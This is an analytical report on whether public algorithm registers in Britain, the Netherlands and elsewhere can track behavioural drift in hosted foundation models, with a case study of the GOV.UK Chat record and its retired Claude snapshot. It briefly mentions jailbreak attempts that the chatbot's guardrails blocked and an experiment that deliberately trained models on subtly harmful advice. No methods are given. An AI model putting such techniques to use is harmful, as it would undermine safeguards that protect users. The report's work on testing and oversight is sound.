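# Can Public Algorithm Registers Detect Behavioural Drift in Deployed Foundation Models?

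## Algorithm registers and changes in deployed models

An algorithm register is a public list of the algorithms and artificial intelligence (AI) systems that public bodies use, with a structured description of each. Each system's entry is called a record, and the schema is the set of fields that officials fill in for every record. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the first city registers on 28 September 2020. Saidot, a Finnish company that makes tools for explaining AI projects, built both. The registers were short on launch day, according to The Next Web's *Amsterdam and Helsinki become first cities to launch AI registers* (2020). Helsinki listed four chatbots and a system that manages the city library's collection. Amsterdam listed automated parking control, a tool that analyses residents' reports about problems in public space, and an algorithm that estimates how likely a holiday rental is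 to be illegal.

VentureBeat's *Amsterdam and Helsinki launch algorithm registries to bring transparency* linked the launch to two recent controversies. A Dutch court had ordered the government to stop using SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, and Britain had seen street protests over an algorithm that gave better exam grades to pupils from private schools. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's work on digital rights, later explained the city's motives in Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register’s success* (2026). Kalshoven argued that secrecy causes distrust and that people cannot challenge a decision if they cannot find out how officials reached it. Publishing also pushes the city to keep checking its own algorithms for discrimination.

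*Dutch Comfort* (Cath and Jansen, 2021) pointed out that listing was voluntary and that neither Amsterdam nor Helsinki had included systems for law enforcement or welfare, where the Dutch scandals had occurred. Registers still spread. The Netherlands opened a national register in December 2022, which absorbed Amsterdam's in January 2025, and the United Kingdom made its own recording standard mandatory for central government departments in 2024. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) cites counts of 34 registers in the European Union and 69 repositories worldwide.

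Amsterdam's stated aim was for residents to have "understandable and current information" about the algorithms that affect them, according to the city's register, as quoted by the Public Buyers Community, a European Commission site. Keeping that information current has become difficult because many public services now rely on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model on which developers build many different applications. A public body that runs its own software decides when that software changes, but a company usually hosts the foundation model on its own servers and can change what runs there after the public body has published its record.

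### One question, from the app to the answer

GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot in the British government's mobile app, is an example of a service that depends on three organisations. Anthropic, the provider, makes the language model. Amazon Web Services (AWS), the host, serves the model over a network. The Government Digital Service, the deployer, runs the chatbot. The agency opened it to all users of the app in May 2026, when the app had 563,000 registered users, according to Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026).

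The system's record in the British register, *GOV.UK Chat*, published by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in October 2025, gives the example question "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a UTR is the reference number that identifies a taxpayer). Software first searches the question for anything that looks like a phone number, email address or card number, and rejects the question if it finds one. A language model, listed in the record as Claude Sonnet 4, then classifies the message, for example as a greeting, a request for personal advice or a question that official guidance can answer. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) adds that a guardrail, or safety filter, blocks inappropriate queries before the model composes an answer.

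The UTR question passes, and a second model turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The system then retrieves passages with similar numbers from an index of roughly 700,000 chunks of text from about 100,000 GOV.UK pages. A re-ranking step moves up the types of document that are more current and relevant. Claude then writes an answer using the question, the retrieved passages and the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user does not see and that here tell the model to rely only on GOV.UK guidance. Another pass through a language model checks the draft for tone, quality and any advice that the service should not give. The user then sees the answer, with links to the source pages.

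The deployed configuration includes everything that shapes the answer: the model version, the system prompt, the filters, the retrieval sources, any tools, the routing and the settings. Settings can matter as much as the model. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) trained versions of a small open model on medical advice, with varying shares of it subtly harmful. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, their answers looked no worse than those of a model trained on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful. When Kaplan switched the reasoning off, the same models, with their parameters unchanged, gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Kaplan induced this damage deliberately, so the experiment gives no estimate of how often it happens in real services. But a deployer who shortens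 the reasoning to save money may get different behaviour from an unchanged model.

### Where a change can enter

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) sort changes after release into three layers. Model-layer changes alter the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. A provider may train the model further, or the host may store the weights less precisely to cut running costs. For GOV.UK Chat, the clearest example would be replacing Claude Sonnet 4 with a successor.

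The system layer includes the remaining components: system prompts, safety classifiers, retrieval, tools, routing and the amount of computation used for each answer. Both the deploying organisation and the model provider can change it. The Government Digital Service has reworked its system prompt and says that it is still developing retrieval. Its index of GOV.UK pages changes daily, so a civil servant who edits a web page can change the UTR answer. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* promises fixed weights for each model identifier, but warns that the company's request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and that this occasionally produces "minor differences in observable behavior", which it does not quantify.

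Changes at the surface layer concern how the user reaches the model. A model with the same name can behave differently in a company's own chatbot than through its application programming interface (API), which lets other software use the model. Behaviour can also differ between hosts. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure cloud applies a content filter to GPT-5 models by default, and that OpenAI's own API does not apply this filter. A researcher who tried to test GOV.UK Chat by sending questions straight to Claude would be testing the model without the British government's instructions, pages or guardrails.

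A model's name is therefore weak evidence about its behaviour, and sometimes it does not even identify the model. A snapshot is one fixed version with its own identifier. The record for GOV.UK Chat gives a dated one, `eu.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-20250514-v1:0`. An alias is a name that stays the same while the snapshot behind it can change. OpenAI announced in its *Changelog* on 7 October 2026 that its alias `chat-latest` now pointed to a newer snapshot. Google Cloud moves its auto-updated aliases to each new stable model. DeepSeek, a Chinese provider, kept the name `deepseek-chat` through ten documented releases in nineteen months, by Abraham and Bucknall's count.

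The form of a model's name does not show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. On Anthropic's API, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias but `claude-sonnet-4-6` is a snapshot, because the company changed its naming scheme between the two. An official who copies either name into a register may well not know which kind it is.

Choosing a snapshot only delays a change of model, since providers retire old versions. Microsoft lets government customers of Azure set a standard deployment to upgrade whenever there is a new default version, or only when its current version expires. They can also opt out of automatic upgrades, in which case the deployment stops working on the day the model retires.

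### Drift, silent updates and ordinary noise

Behavioural drift is a change over time in how a deployed system responds to the same kinds of input, whatever the cause. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for unintended changes that can violate an application's expectations of the model. Outsiders can rarely tell what a provider intended, so the broader sense is more practical here. It also covers changes to a system whose label stays the same. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) asks whether an endpoint still labelled `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` has the same configuration today as when it was evaluated last month.

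A silent update is a change that affects a model's behaviour and that nobody has publicly tied to a named version and a date. Many updates are not silent. On 25 September 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that it had fixed a bug that degraded image understanding in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The model names stayed the same, but the company published the names and the date and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. That fix could still cause drift, and a silent update could have no effect on what a particular public service does.

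Two things look like drift and are not. One is a change in what people ask. In January, as the British deadline for tax returns approaches, more users will want to know about UTRs. If the chatbot declines tax questions more often than other questions, its overall refusal rate will go up although the system has not changed at all. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests, and on a fresh set as well to see how the system copes when requests change. For the comparison between one version and the next it offers a simple statistic, *D*: the probability that a request leads to a different type of outcome after the update. On a fixed set of *n* requests, a tester can estimate it as

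$$D \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[a_i \neq b_i]$$

Here *a* is the old version's type of outcome for request *i*, such as answering, declining or passing the user to a person, and *b* is the new version's. Each request counts as 1 if the two differ and as 0 if they match, so *D* is the share of the fixed set for which the outcome type differs. If 10 of 200 test questions get an answer in March and a refusal in June, *D* is 0.05. Both versions face the same questions, so the January rush cannot affect *D*. *RADE* acknowledges that *D* misses changes within an outcome type. If the chatbot answers both times but gives the wrong form the second time, the request still counts as 0, so somebody has to score the content as well.

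Random variation can also look like drift, because language models often give different answers to an identical question with no update in between. Kaplan supplies a baseline for *D* with what he calls a null test, in which the tester compares two independent samples from the same model, so any difference is noise. The nearest published figures that Kaplan found come from a comparison of 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which answers from the same version differed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If GOV.UK Chat were as noisy as the second figure, 10 changed outcomes in 200 would be no evidence of drift, because about 14 would change anyway. At the first figure, between five and six would change, so 10 would be a reason to run more questions, though hardly proof of drift.

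Some authors also use "drift" for this noise. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) ran the same prompts 20 or 30 times on two models and called the variation "baseline behavioural drift". The experiment is sensible, but the label can confuse readers because it implies that a system can drift without changing.

### Announcing, detecting and explaining a change

Noticing that a public chatbot has changed sounds like a single job, but it involves three, and different people can do each of them.

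Whoever changes a model is responsible for announcing the change. OpenAI does this publicly in its changelog. Microsoft tells its Azure customers at least two weeks before a new version of an OpenAI model becomes the default, and it emails retirement notices to the subscription's owners and contributors. These notices reach the public body, but citizens who use its service and journalists see them only if the public body passes them on. A register would be a natural place to do so. However, an announcement does not show how the change affects a particular service.

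Detecting a change means finding a difference in behaviour larger than the noise. It requires access to the system and earlier results for comparison, but no knowledge of the cause, so an outsider can in principle do it without anybody's cooperation.

Explaining a change is harder. When Chishti and colleagues tested Claude models through the ordinary web interface, a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They took this as a hint of a silent change in infrastructure. They may be right, but they ran each prompt only three to five times, and they report elsewhere in the paper that identical prompts could pass in one run and fail in another. They list new weights, a modified safety policy, a change in the serving system and chance as possible causes of such a shift. For GOV.UK Chat, the possible causes also include the deployer's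 own edits and the daily changes to the web pages. Several of these causes can produce the same answer, so no amount of outside testing will reliably separate them without a dated account of what changed.

### Five information needs

An outsider who wants to notice drift in a public service and explain it needs five kinds of information.

1. Identity means the exact snapshot and the rest of the deployed configuration, without which nobody can tell whether a test result or a provider's notice concerns this service at all.
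2. History is a dated list of changes to that configuration, and it is needed to match a shift in behaviour with a possible cause.
3. A baseline consists of test results for a known configuration, because a claim that answers have changed requires a record of what they were before.
4. Repeated measurement means running the same test battery, a fixed set of prompts with scoring rules, again and again, since a silent update comes with no notice that it is time to look.
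5. Incidents are dated reports of things that went wrong in use, which matter because a test battery covers only the failures that its makers thought of.

Some public bodies should already have part of this information. Microsoft advises its customers to keep a central inventory of every model they use, with its version, upgrade policy, retirement stage and responsible owner. Such an inventory would meet much of the first need and begin to meet the second, though Microsoft recommends it for planning migrations and does not mention publishing it.

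## What the registers ask public bodies to record

The British and Dutch governments each give officials a detailed form for describing an algorithm. Only the British form has a field for the version of each model, and neither form has a field for incidents.

British officials fill in records under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS). The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), splits each record into two tiers. Tier 1 is a few plain sentences for the general public. Tier 2, for journalists, campaigners and other specialists, covers who is responsible for the tool, why the public body uses it, how it fits into decisions, its technical specification and its risks. The Dutch interior ministry's manual, *Algoritmeregister Publicatiestandaard* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken, 2024), explains each of the 32 fields in the Dutch form.

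Amsterdam has used the Dutch form since its own register became part of the national one. According to Digital Government, the merger reduced the city's management costs. Most of Amsterdam's records were already in the national register. OECD's *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (2024), a survey of 83 registers and similar lists, found 41 Amsterdam records in the national register and four systems in the city's own. Only two of those four were also in the national register.

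At the time of the OECD's survey, Helsinki had a separate register in Finnish, Swedish and English. When the registers launched in 2020, VentureBeat reported that records in both cities described the training data, how officials used the algorithm's predictions and the checks for bias and risk. Eurocities, a network of European cities, later turned the two cities' practice into a common schema. Wray (2023) reported in *Standard launched to help cities open up about algorithms* that nine cities helped to develop it, including Barcelona, Rotterdam and Sofia. Eurocities wanted other cities to be able to adopt it straight away without further investment. Eurocities' *Algorithm transparency standard* (2023) outlines the schema in six groups of fields and gives a few examples from most groups.

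France sets its requirements by statute, whereas the others use a form. Article L. 312-1-3 of the code on relations between the public and the administration requires public bodies with at least 50 staff to publish online the rules that define their main algorithms, if those algorithms are the basis for decisions about individuals. The article does not list the fields to record, and cities such as Nantes and Antibes have drawn up their own inventories. According to the OECD survey, Antibes also provides a file explaining its column headings, and Nantes provides instructions for using its register.

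In the table, "not named" means that the Eurocities outline does not mention such a field, although the full schema may contain one.

| Information need | Dutch standard (Amsterdam since 2025) | UK ATRS | Eurocities outline (from Amsterdam and Helsinki) | French statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity: model version | No field | Free text, for each model | Not named | Not required |
| History: maintenance | No field | Free text | Not named | Not required |
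| History: date of last change | Website dates each record | Dated versions of each record | Not named | Not required |
| History: earlier versions | Daily web archive of the site | Archive of old records | Not named | Not required |
| Baseline: performance | No field | Free text, for each model | Not named | Not required |
| Repeated measurement: monitoring | Only within free text on risks | Only within free text on maintenance and performance | Field for performance monitoring | Not required |
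| Incidents | No field | No field | Not named | Not required |
| Is publication compulsory? | No | Yes, for central government | No | Yes, for algorithms behind individual decisions |

### Which model, and which version

The British guidance illustrates its fields with a fictional council that uses software to allocate secondary school places. One of the software's two models estimates how long a child's journey to school would take, and the other, called Y-Admissions, applies the admissions rules. The council has entered "v4.1" under "Model version".

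The guidance offers nothing more on the field and does not define a version. The fictional council doesn't need a definition, because it and its supplier number their own releases. For a hosted foundation model, an official could enter the name of a model family, an alias or a dated snapshot. Only the snapshot would meet the need for identity, so an official can complete the field in the British schema without supplying the most important fact about a hosted model.

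The field for the model's version is fairly new. The October 2022 schema, *Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2022), had one field for the type of method, such as linear regression, and none for the version. The later layout also gives each model its own section, which suits a service like GOV.UK Chat that uses more than one model. A separate field for system architecture covers the digital services that the tool depends on, so officials could name the host there. The system prompt, the safety filters and the model's settings have no fields of their own.

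The Dutch form comes closest with a field called "Technische werking" (technical operation), which holds up to 5,000 characters. Officials should describe the input, the output and what happens in between, and must at least state whether the algorithm is self-learning. For neural networks and other complex models, the manual suggests linking to further documentation. An official could name a model snapshot in this field, but the instructions don't prompt them to. The only version number the form requires is for the form itself.

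A second Dutch field is for the supplier's name, in up to 200 characters. Suppose a local software firm builds a council's chatbot on a model from Anthropic. The register would probably name the firm, since it supplied the chatbot, and a reader who saw Anthropic announce a change would then have no reason to connect it to this council. The British guidance handles such chains better because it includes a question about which company is responsible for which part of the tool, and it mentions the case of a supplier that bought the model from another company.

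Most registers do not even name a system's developer. The OECD survey found 23 registers that disclose whether an outside developer built the system, and only nine that name the developer.

The Dutch standard also allows only one organisation per record. If 40 councils use the same chatbot, the register should contain 40 records, and when the model changes, an official at each council has to find out and edit that council's record. Suppliers can reduce the initial work, because the register's web form has included templates with their own descriptions since February 2024 (Algorithm Register, *Release notes*, 2024). The notes do not mention any way for a supplier to correct all the resulting records at once.

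### Maintenance and dates

The British standard included a maintenance field early on. In the 2022 schema, this field "gives details on the maintenance schedule and frequency of any reviews", and it covers work by both the supplier and the public body. The fictional council writes that it reviews its tool once a year, before the admissions round, and that the travel model will occasionally receive newer data.

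An entry like this describes a plan, but a history requires a log of the changes made. Readers of the council's record can learn when to expect changes, but not whether last year's review led to one. For a hosted model, the plan is even less useful because the provider and the host decide when many of the changes happen.

Dates of updates are easier to find, but they refer to the record rather than the system. The *Algorithmic Transparency Standard* of 2022 had an optional field for every date on which a public body had updated its report. The Dutch website shows when each record was last changed. On the Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page, three neighbouring records were last changed on 17 September 2025, at 11:53, 11:54 and 11:55. One concerns the quality of address data in the population register and another the city's low-emission zones. An official probably edited the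 records one after another, since unrelated systems are unlikely to have changed a minute apart. The timestamp shows that somebody edited the description, but the system itself may have changed months earlier or not at all.

Old versions of records survive in both countries. In Britain the latest version is in the main repository and earlier dated versions are in GOV.UK's archive. The Dutch register has a daily web archive, and visitors can download all records as a spreadsheet. Since May 2024 the Dutch web form has also kept each saved draft, but the release notes list this as a tool for editors, not visitors. An outsider could compare old copies from either country's archive to see when the text of a record changed. This would produce a usable history of the model if officials entered exact model snapshots and corrected the entries promptly.

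The British rules on updating are loose. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* recommends that teams "review their records every few months", and they can request a correction at any time. When the standard itself is revised, teams need not redo old records in the new format unless something else requires an update, "for example, if the tool has changed". This implies that teams should update a record when the tool changes, but the guidance sets no deadline and does not specify whether a new model snapshot, an edited system prompt or a fix on the provider's side counts as a change.

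If a team checks its record every four months, a hosted model updated at DeepSeek's pace of about one release every eight weeks will typically have had two releases between checks. Because the model's name has stayed the same, the team might see nothing to correct.

Retirement is the only change with an explicit rule. When a public body stops using a tool, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) calls for an updated record with the phase set to "Retired". The Dutch form has an end date and a status for algorithms no longer in use, but public bodies do not have to list those algorithms. The manual sets no interval for reviewing a record.

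### Performance and monitoring

"Model performance" is the British field closest to a baseline. The 2022 schema defined it as "details on the model or tool's performance", together with any known biases. Both that schema and the later guidance suggest measures of accuracy, such as precision (the share of flagged cases that are real) and recall (the share of real cases that the tool flags), as well as measures of privacy and computing efficiency. The later guidance leaves the choice of measures to the public body.

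Precision and recall suit a tool that sorts cases, such as one that flags possible fraud. A chatbot needs other measures, such as how often its answers are correct, how often it declines a question it should answer and how often it gives advice outside its remit. The guidance mentions none of these. Two departments running chatbots on the same model could both fill in the field properly but report different measures, and nobody could compare their results.

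A baseline must also come from a known configuration. Under the guidance, public bodies are not asked to record the test date, the questions used or the snapshot tested. The version and performance fields are in the same section of the record, so readers will assume that the figures describe the version listed. If an official updates the version but leaves the old figures in place, the record will show the old model's results for the new one, and could mislead readers even though nobody wrote anything false.

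The fictional council's record shows how much detail the field could hold. The supplier regularly tests whether Y-Admissions runs without errors and meets its objectives. The council also compares how often pupils of different sexes and religions get their preferred schools, and it reconfigures the model if the resulting parity score is not above 0.85. The guidance does not give a formula for the score, but the usual one divides the lower rate by the higher. If 90% of girls and 72% of boys got a preferred school, the score would be 0.80 and the council would have to reconfigure the model. The record links to graphs of the scores from before and after the tool's introduction.

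This is a baseline with repeated measurement and a threshold for action. A real department could publish the same information for a chatbot, using a fixed set of questions instead of the parity score. It could also satisfy the guidance with a sentence saying that it tested the model before launch.

The Dutch register has no field for performance. Officials can mention monitoring under risk management, in up to 2,500 characters, where the manual lists "periodic monitoring" as one way of dealing with risks. Its example is a set of traffic lights that is constantly monitored so that staff notice quickly when a sensor fails, and occasionally checked for whether the waiting times are fair. A reader of this example learns that the city monitors the lights, but not what the monitoring has found.

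The Eurocities outline includes a field for performance monitoring, grouped with human intervention and the procedure for objections under oversight. Given this grouping, the field is probably meant for a description of how the city monitors an algorithm, though a city could add results. Similarly, twelve American inventories in the OECD survey record whether the responsible office has access to a system's code, or monitors or audits its performance. This information is useful, but it doesn't give an outsider an earlier score to compare with a new one.

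### Incidents

Both national forms cover possible risks rather than incidents that have already happened. Under the British guidance, officials should describe the risks, the measures against them, and how people can appeal. The Dutch form requires a contact address where citizens and journalists can ask about an algorithm or its consequences. Someone might well use that address to complain about a chatbot's wrong answer, but the form has no field where the public body would report the complaint.

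The school example again includes more useful information than the form requires. The council counts how often staff override the tool's decisions and how many parents successfully challenge an allocation. A sudden rise in either number would be a good warning that the tool or its applicants had changed. The council mentions these counts under model performance, where another public body might not think to include them.

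The OECD survey found no register that publishes a system's positive or negative effects or the people harmed by it. Its findings about what registers lack need some caution, because they also list procurement procedures and impact assessments as missing, and the 2022 British standard had fields for both. On incidents, though, the survey's finding is consistent with the texts of the two national standards.

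### Who has to publish

The British requirement to publish comes from government policy, not an act of Parliament. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* covers all government departments, and the agencies and other arm's-length bodies that provide frontline services or regularly deal with the public. The rollout began with 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority. The standard is only a recommendation for local councils and the rest of the public sector.

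A tool is in scope if it has reached at least the pilot stage and either significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts with the public directly. A department must register a public chatbot, and also a language model that summarises responses to a public consultation, even though officials then read the summaries. It need not register an internal helpdesk chatbot or civil servants' occasional use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise meetings. These exclusions keep the number of records manageable, but they also mean that the register cannot show drift in such internal tools, however many officials rely on them.

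The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Officials are to treat the complete record as if somebody had requested it under the act. They publish what they would have to release, and may remove or describe more vaguely what they could withhold. They can also mark a field as exempt and give the reason. They publish nothing if they could not even confirm that the tool exists, though according to the policy this should be unusual.

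Vagueness is the larger problem for anyone trying to detect drift. The policy allows flexibility on technical detail in general, and suggests "a broad summary of how a tool works" where the exact system architecture is too sensitive. Citizens can still learn from such a summary what a chatbot is for, but it is nearly useless for matching the chatbot to a provider's changelog, which requires the exact identifier.

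Commercial secrecy is a weak reason to withhold a snapshot's name, because providers print these identifiers in their public documentation. The policy also warns departments against using the commercial exemption too broadly, and says that companies selling to government should be comfortable with this level of openness. Security is a more serious concern, because somebody who knows how to get round one snapshot's safeguards could search the register for services that use it. The British guidance says of such concerns that "obscurity is a weak cyber security defence", and that a system endangered by publication probably has weaknesses to fix anyway. That is persuasive for ordinary software, which its owner can repair, but a department cannot repair the weights of a hosted model, so it may sometimes have a reasonable case for delay.

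Dutch public bodies have no legal duty to register their algorithms. When parliament asked whether such a duty would be useful, the state secretary, Eddie van Marum, answered in September 2025 that it was not opportune for the time being. In Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), he favours audits and a shared framework that auditors can use to check a public body's use of algorithms. The voluntary register still grew from 675 records at the start of 2025 to 1,421 by April 2026, according to the letter and the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

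The Dutch register's website will not publish a record unless six of its visible fields are filled in: name, short description, organisation, status, contact details and publication category. Of these, only the description might reveal anything about the technology. Twelve more fields are optional, but the website displays "field not filled in" if officials leave them empty, which usefully lets readers distinguish a missing answer from a question that was never asked. This does not ensure that the answers given are good. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that government auditors found most substantive fields below the standard.

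The French duty is legally binding, but it fits foundation models badly. It applies only when an algorithm is the basis for a decision about an individual, such as a benefit payment or a school place, so it does not cover a chatbot that explains how to apply for the benefit. It also requires public bodies to publish the rules that define the algorithm. This works well for a water tariff formula, because a city that changes the formula must also change the published rules, which reveals the change in behaviour. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and it has no comparable set of rules to publish. A French city could publish its system prompt, which would help, but the provider can change the underlying model while the prompt stays the same.

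### Registers worldwide

The British and Dutch forms are more detailed than most. Das and Guha (2026), in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers*, collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries. The records came from both national registers and international collections, such as the Public Sector Tech Watch, which gathers cases from across Europe. They grouped the different columns into 23 harmonised fields. For example, a column for whether "human review" was required and one for whether a "human intervention" took place both counted as a field for human involvement.

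Das and Guha refer to 17 registers and collections, although their 120 pairwise comparisons correspond to 16. All of them record the system's name and the responsible organisation. Fifteen record the type of technology, and 14 include a description and a stage, such as pilot or in use. Other fields are much less common. Das and Guha found risks only in the Dutch and American schemas, the legal basis only in the French and Dutch ones, and external evaluation only in the French and American ones. Only the American schema had a field for appeals.

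These counts are a little too low. Das and Guha list no British field for risks or appeals, but the ATRS guidance has both. Their data came from published records rather than the instructions to officials, which may explain the difference. The general pattern is still believable, because the OECD's list of the ten most common fields is similar. It covers names, purposes, responsible offices, methods, data and contacts, but not versions, performance or incidents.

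Public bodies do not always fill in the fields a register provides. Das and Guha examined 187 pairings of a register with a field. In 115 of them every record had an entry, and in 24 fewer than half did. The United States had the broadest schema, with 21 of the 23 fields, and the lowest average completion, at 54.9%. Argentina reached 100% with five fields and Singapore with eight. Longer forms may collect more blanks, which is an argument against adding a dozen technical fields for every algorithm. That argument is weakened by Britain, whose records were more than 99% complete under one of the longer forms in the OECD survey, with 37 variables. Completeness here means only that a field contains something, so "Claude" would count as much as a full snapshot identifier.

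The schemas are not growing more alike. Das and Guha measured the similarity of each pair as the number of fields both have divided by the number at least one has, and the average was 0.53. Pairs that started within two years of each other averaged 0.540 and the rest 0.504, a difference that could be due to chance. If one country's form has a version field, other countries will not add one just because time passes.

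Coverage is patchy too. Das and Guha looked for systems that appeared in both a country's national register and its Public Sector Tech Watch records. They matched only nine systems between the 1,507 Dutch records in the national register and the 168 in the European collection. For Britain they matched six, although each source had more than 130 records. They may have missed some pairs because names and descriptions differ, and the two sources collect different things. Even so, a researcher could not rely on one list to find every public service built on a particular model.

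The comparison cannot show which registers record a model's version. Das and Guha left out registers run by single cities or agencies, including those of Helsinki, Nantes and Antibes. They also set aside "administrative and technical metadata" when they built their 23 fields, and could easily have dropped version numbers and dates of change with it. They recommend that all registers share a common core of a system identifier, the responsible organisation, the stage of use and the date of the last update, with optional modules on matters such as procurement, risk and evaluation. The date would help in tracing a system's history, but neither the core nor the modules mention the model's version.

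## What published records say about the models in use

DSIT's record for GOV.UK Chat, published on 7 October 2025, names an exact snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4 in its version field. AWS shut that snapshot down on 14 October 2026. Other parts of the record went out of date sooner. On 9 June 2026 it still described a trial for at most 2,000 people, although the chatbot had been open to every user of the GOV.UK app since March.

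This should be one of the better records. The Government Digital Service runs the chatbot and also develops the recording standard, as its *Working in the open* explains, so its staff are unlikely to have misunderstood the form. The agency has also written about the chatbot in blog posts and technical documents, so the record can be checked against other accounts. The record can show what goes wrong even when the deployer knows the rules and answers the version question precisely, though it cannot show how common a problem is, because it is only one of the 155 records counted on GOV.UK's *Document type* page.

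### Looking up the snapshot

The record identifies the model as `eu.anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-20250514-v1:0`. The eight digits are the snapshot's date, 14 May 2025, and the prefix "eu" concerns routing. The record gives the region as Ireland. According to AWS's *Claude Sonnet 4*, a request sent from there may run in any of six European regions, including Stockholm, Milan and Paris.

DSIT also gives an identifier for Amazon's Titan, the model the system uses to find relevant pages. This is useful because a different version of Titan could lead the chatbot to different pages, and so to different answers, even with the same version of Claude. The record lists only one language model for classifying questions, writing answers and checking drafts, so replacing it could change at once which questions the chatbot accepts, what it tells people and which drafts it blocks.

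Anybody with the identifier can look up when the snapshot retires, but the provider and the host give different dates. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* shows that the company announced the retirement on 14 April 2026 and removed the snapshot from its own API on 15 June. AWS kept it running until 14 October. A journalist who checked only Anthropic's list would have put GOV.UK Chat's deadline for replacing its model four months too early. AWS warns customers that only its own dates apply to models on Bedrock, its service for running AI models.

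DSIT names only Anthropic in the field for third parties and mentions AWS further down, in the long descriptions of how the system works, so it takes careful reading to work out that AWS's date is the relevant one.

Requests for the old snapshot now return an error, so if GOV.UK Chat is still answering questions, it is using a different model. The agency may have changed models on the last possible day or many months earlier, and its public writing from the spring of 2026 does not show when. Two of its three blog posts about the chatbot mention Anthropic's models without giving a version, and the third does not mention the model. A help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), says the chatbot uses the same language model as Claude, Anthropic's own chatbot, but Anthropic regularly changes the models behind Claude, so this does not identify a snapshot either.

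AWS promised at least six months' notice before retiring this snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4, so it must have announced the October date by 14 April. The agency officially launched the chatbot a month later, when the only language model in its public record was already due to be retired. DSIT would have to edit the record within five months to keep it accurate. The engineers may well have had a replacement ready or already running, but readers of the record had no way to know.

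### A trial that became a national service

The record's field for the scale of use describes a planned four-week test with up to 2,000 users, after which "access to the tool will be removed." Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that only 641 people took part in the trial, asking 2,670 questions.

The agency then opened the chatbot to all users of the app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, to see how people used it in real conditions. In the seven weeks before the official launch, more than 7,800 people asked over 15,000 questions, according to the Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026).

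| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2025 | DSIT publishes the record, naming the May 2025 snapshot |
| 16 March 2026 | The Government Digital Service publishes results from its trials |
| 26 March 2026 | The chatbot opens quietly to all users of the app |
| 14 April 2026 | Anthropic announces that it will retire the snapshot |
| 14 May 2026 | The Government Digital Service officially launches the chatbot |
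| 9 June 2026 | The record still shows only its original publication date |
| 15 June 2026 | Anthropic retires the snapshot on its own API |
| 14 October 2026 | AWS retires the snapshot on Bedrock |

In June, the record was wrong about the number of users and, taken literally, also implied that the service had closed the previous year. A researcher choosing public chatbots to test for drift could reasonably have excluded this one while it was reaching far more people than before.

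Like the record, DSIT's privacy notice was out of date. On 28 May, two weeks after the official launch, it still described the chatbot as a feature for "iOS test users". The help page was updated on 20 March to mention that the chatbot was in the app, so preparations for the launch included at least one public page, but apparently not the record or the privacy notice.

Eight months passed between publication and 9 June, long enough for at least one of the regular reviews that the British guidance recommends. Opening a closed trial to the whole country also seems a clear enough change to call for an update. DSIT may have corrected the record since then. A correction would help current readers, but unless it dated each switch, it would not help anyone who needed to know in the spring which model was running.

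### Test results outside the record

DSIT describes how the team tests the chatbot. The team measures precision and recall for the steps that sort questions, and uses another language model to score the answers on qualities such as factual precision, factual recall and groundedness (whether an answer sticks to the GOV.UK pages the system retrieved). People also review answers for accuracy and completeness, and testers deliberately try to make the chatbot misbehave. This is sensible and goes well beyond what the form requires, but the record contains no scores. The closest it comes to a result is a remark, under risks, that the current version is "beating industry standards", with no figure or named standard.

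The record mentions "performance estimates for internal communication", and five months after it came out, the Government Digital Service published some of these scores in its March blog post. Accuracy had risen from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The chatbot answered 88% of the questions within its scope and took 10.7 seconds on average. Subject experts and automated tools assess each answer, and the agency counts it as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content. Many of the failures answered only part of a question.

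This is a much better baseline than anything in the register. In the app trial, the team reviewed answers to 1,338 questions within the chatbot's scope. The post does not make clear whether the 90% comes from those answers. If it does, its margin of error is less than two percentage points either way, and a later fall to 85% on a similar set of questions would be strong evidence that something had changed.

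Some of the other figures are weaker. The agency reports that 73% of surveyed app users found the chatbot useful and 64% were satisfied. It analysed only 45 survey responses from the app trial, so these percentages match 33 and 29 people. With so few responses, satisfaction could drop by ten points in the next survey by chance.

The post also reports that during the two pilots, the guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to "jailbreak" the chatbot, or trick it into giving an inappropriate or harmful response. This result is encouraging, but it is still compatible with a true failure rate of about one in 170, and new users may try tricks that the testers never saw. DSIT's record warns that nobody can guarantee that every attempt will fail.

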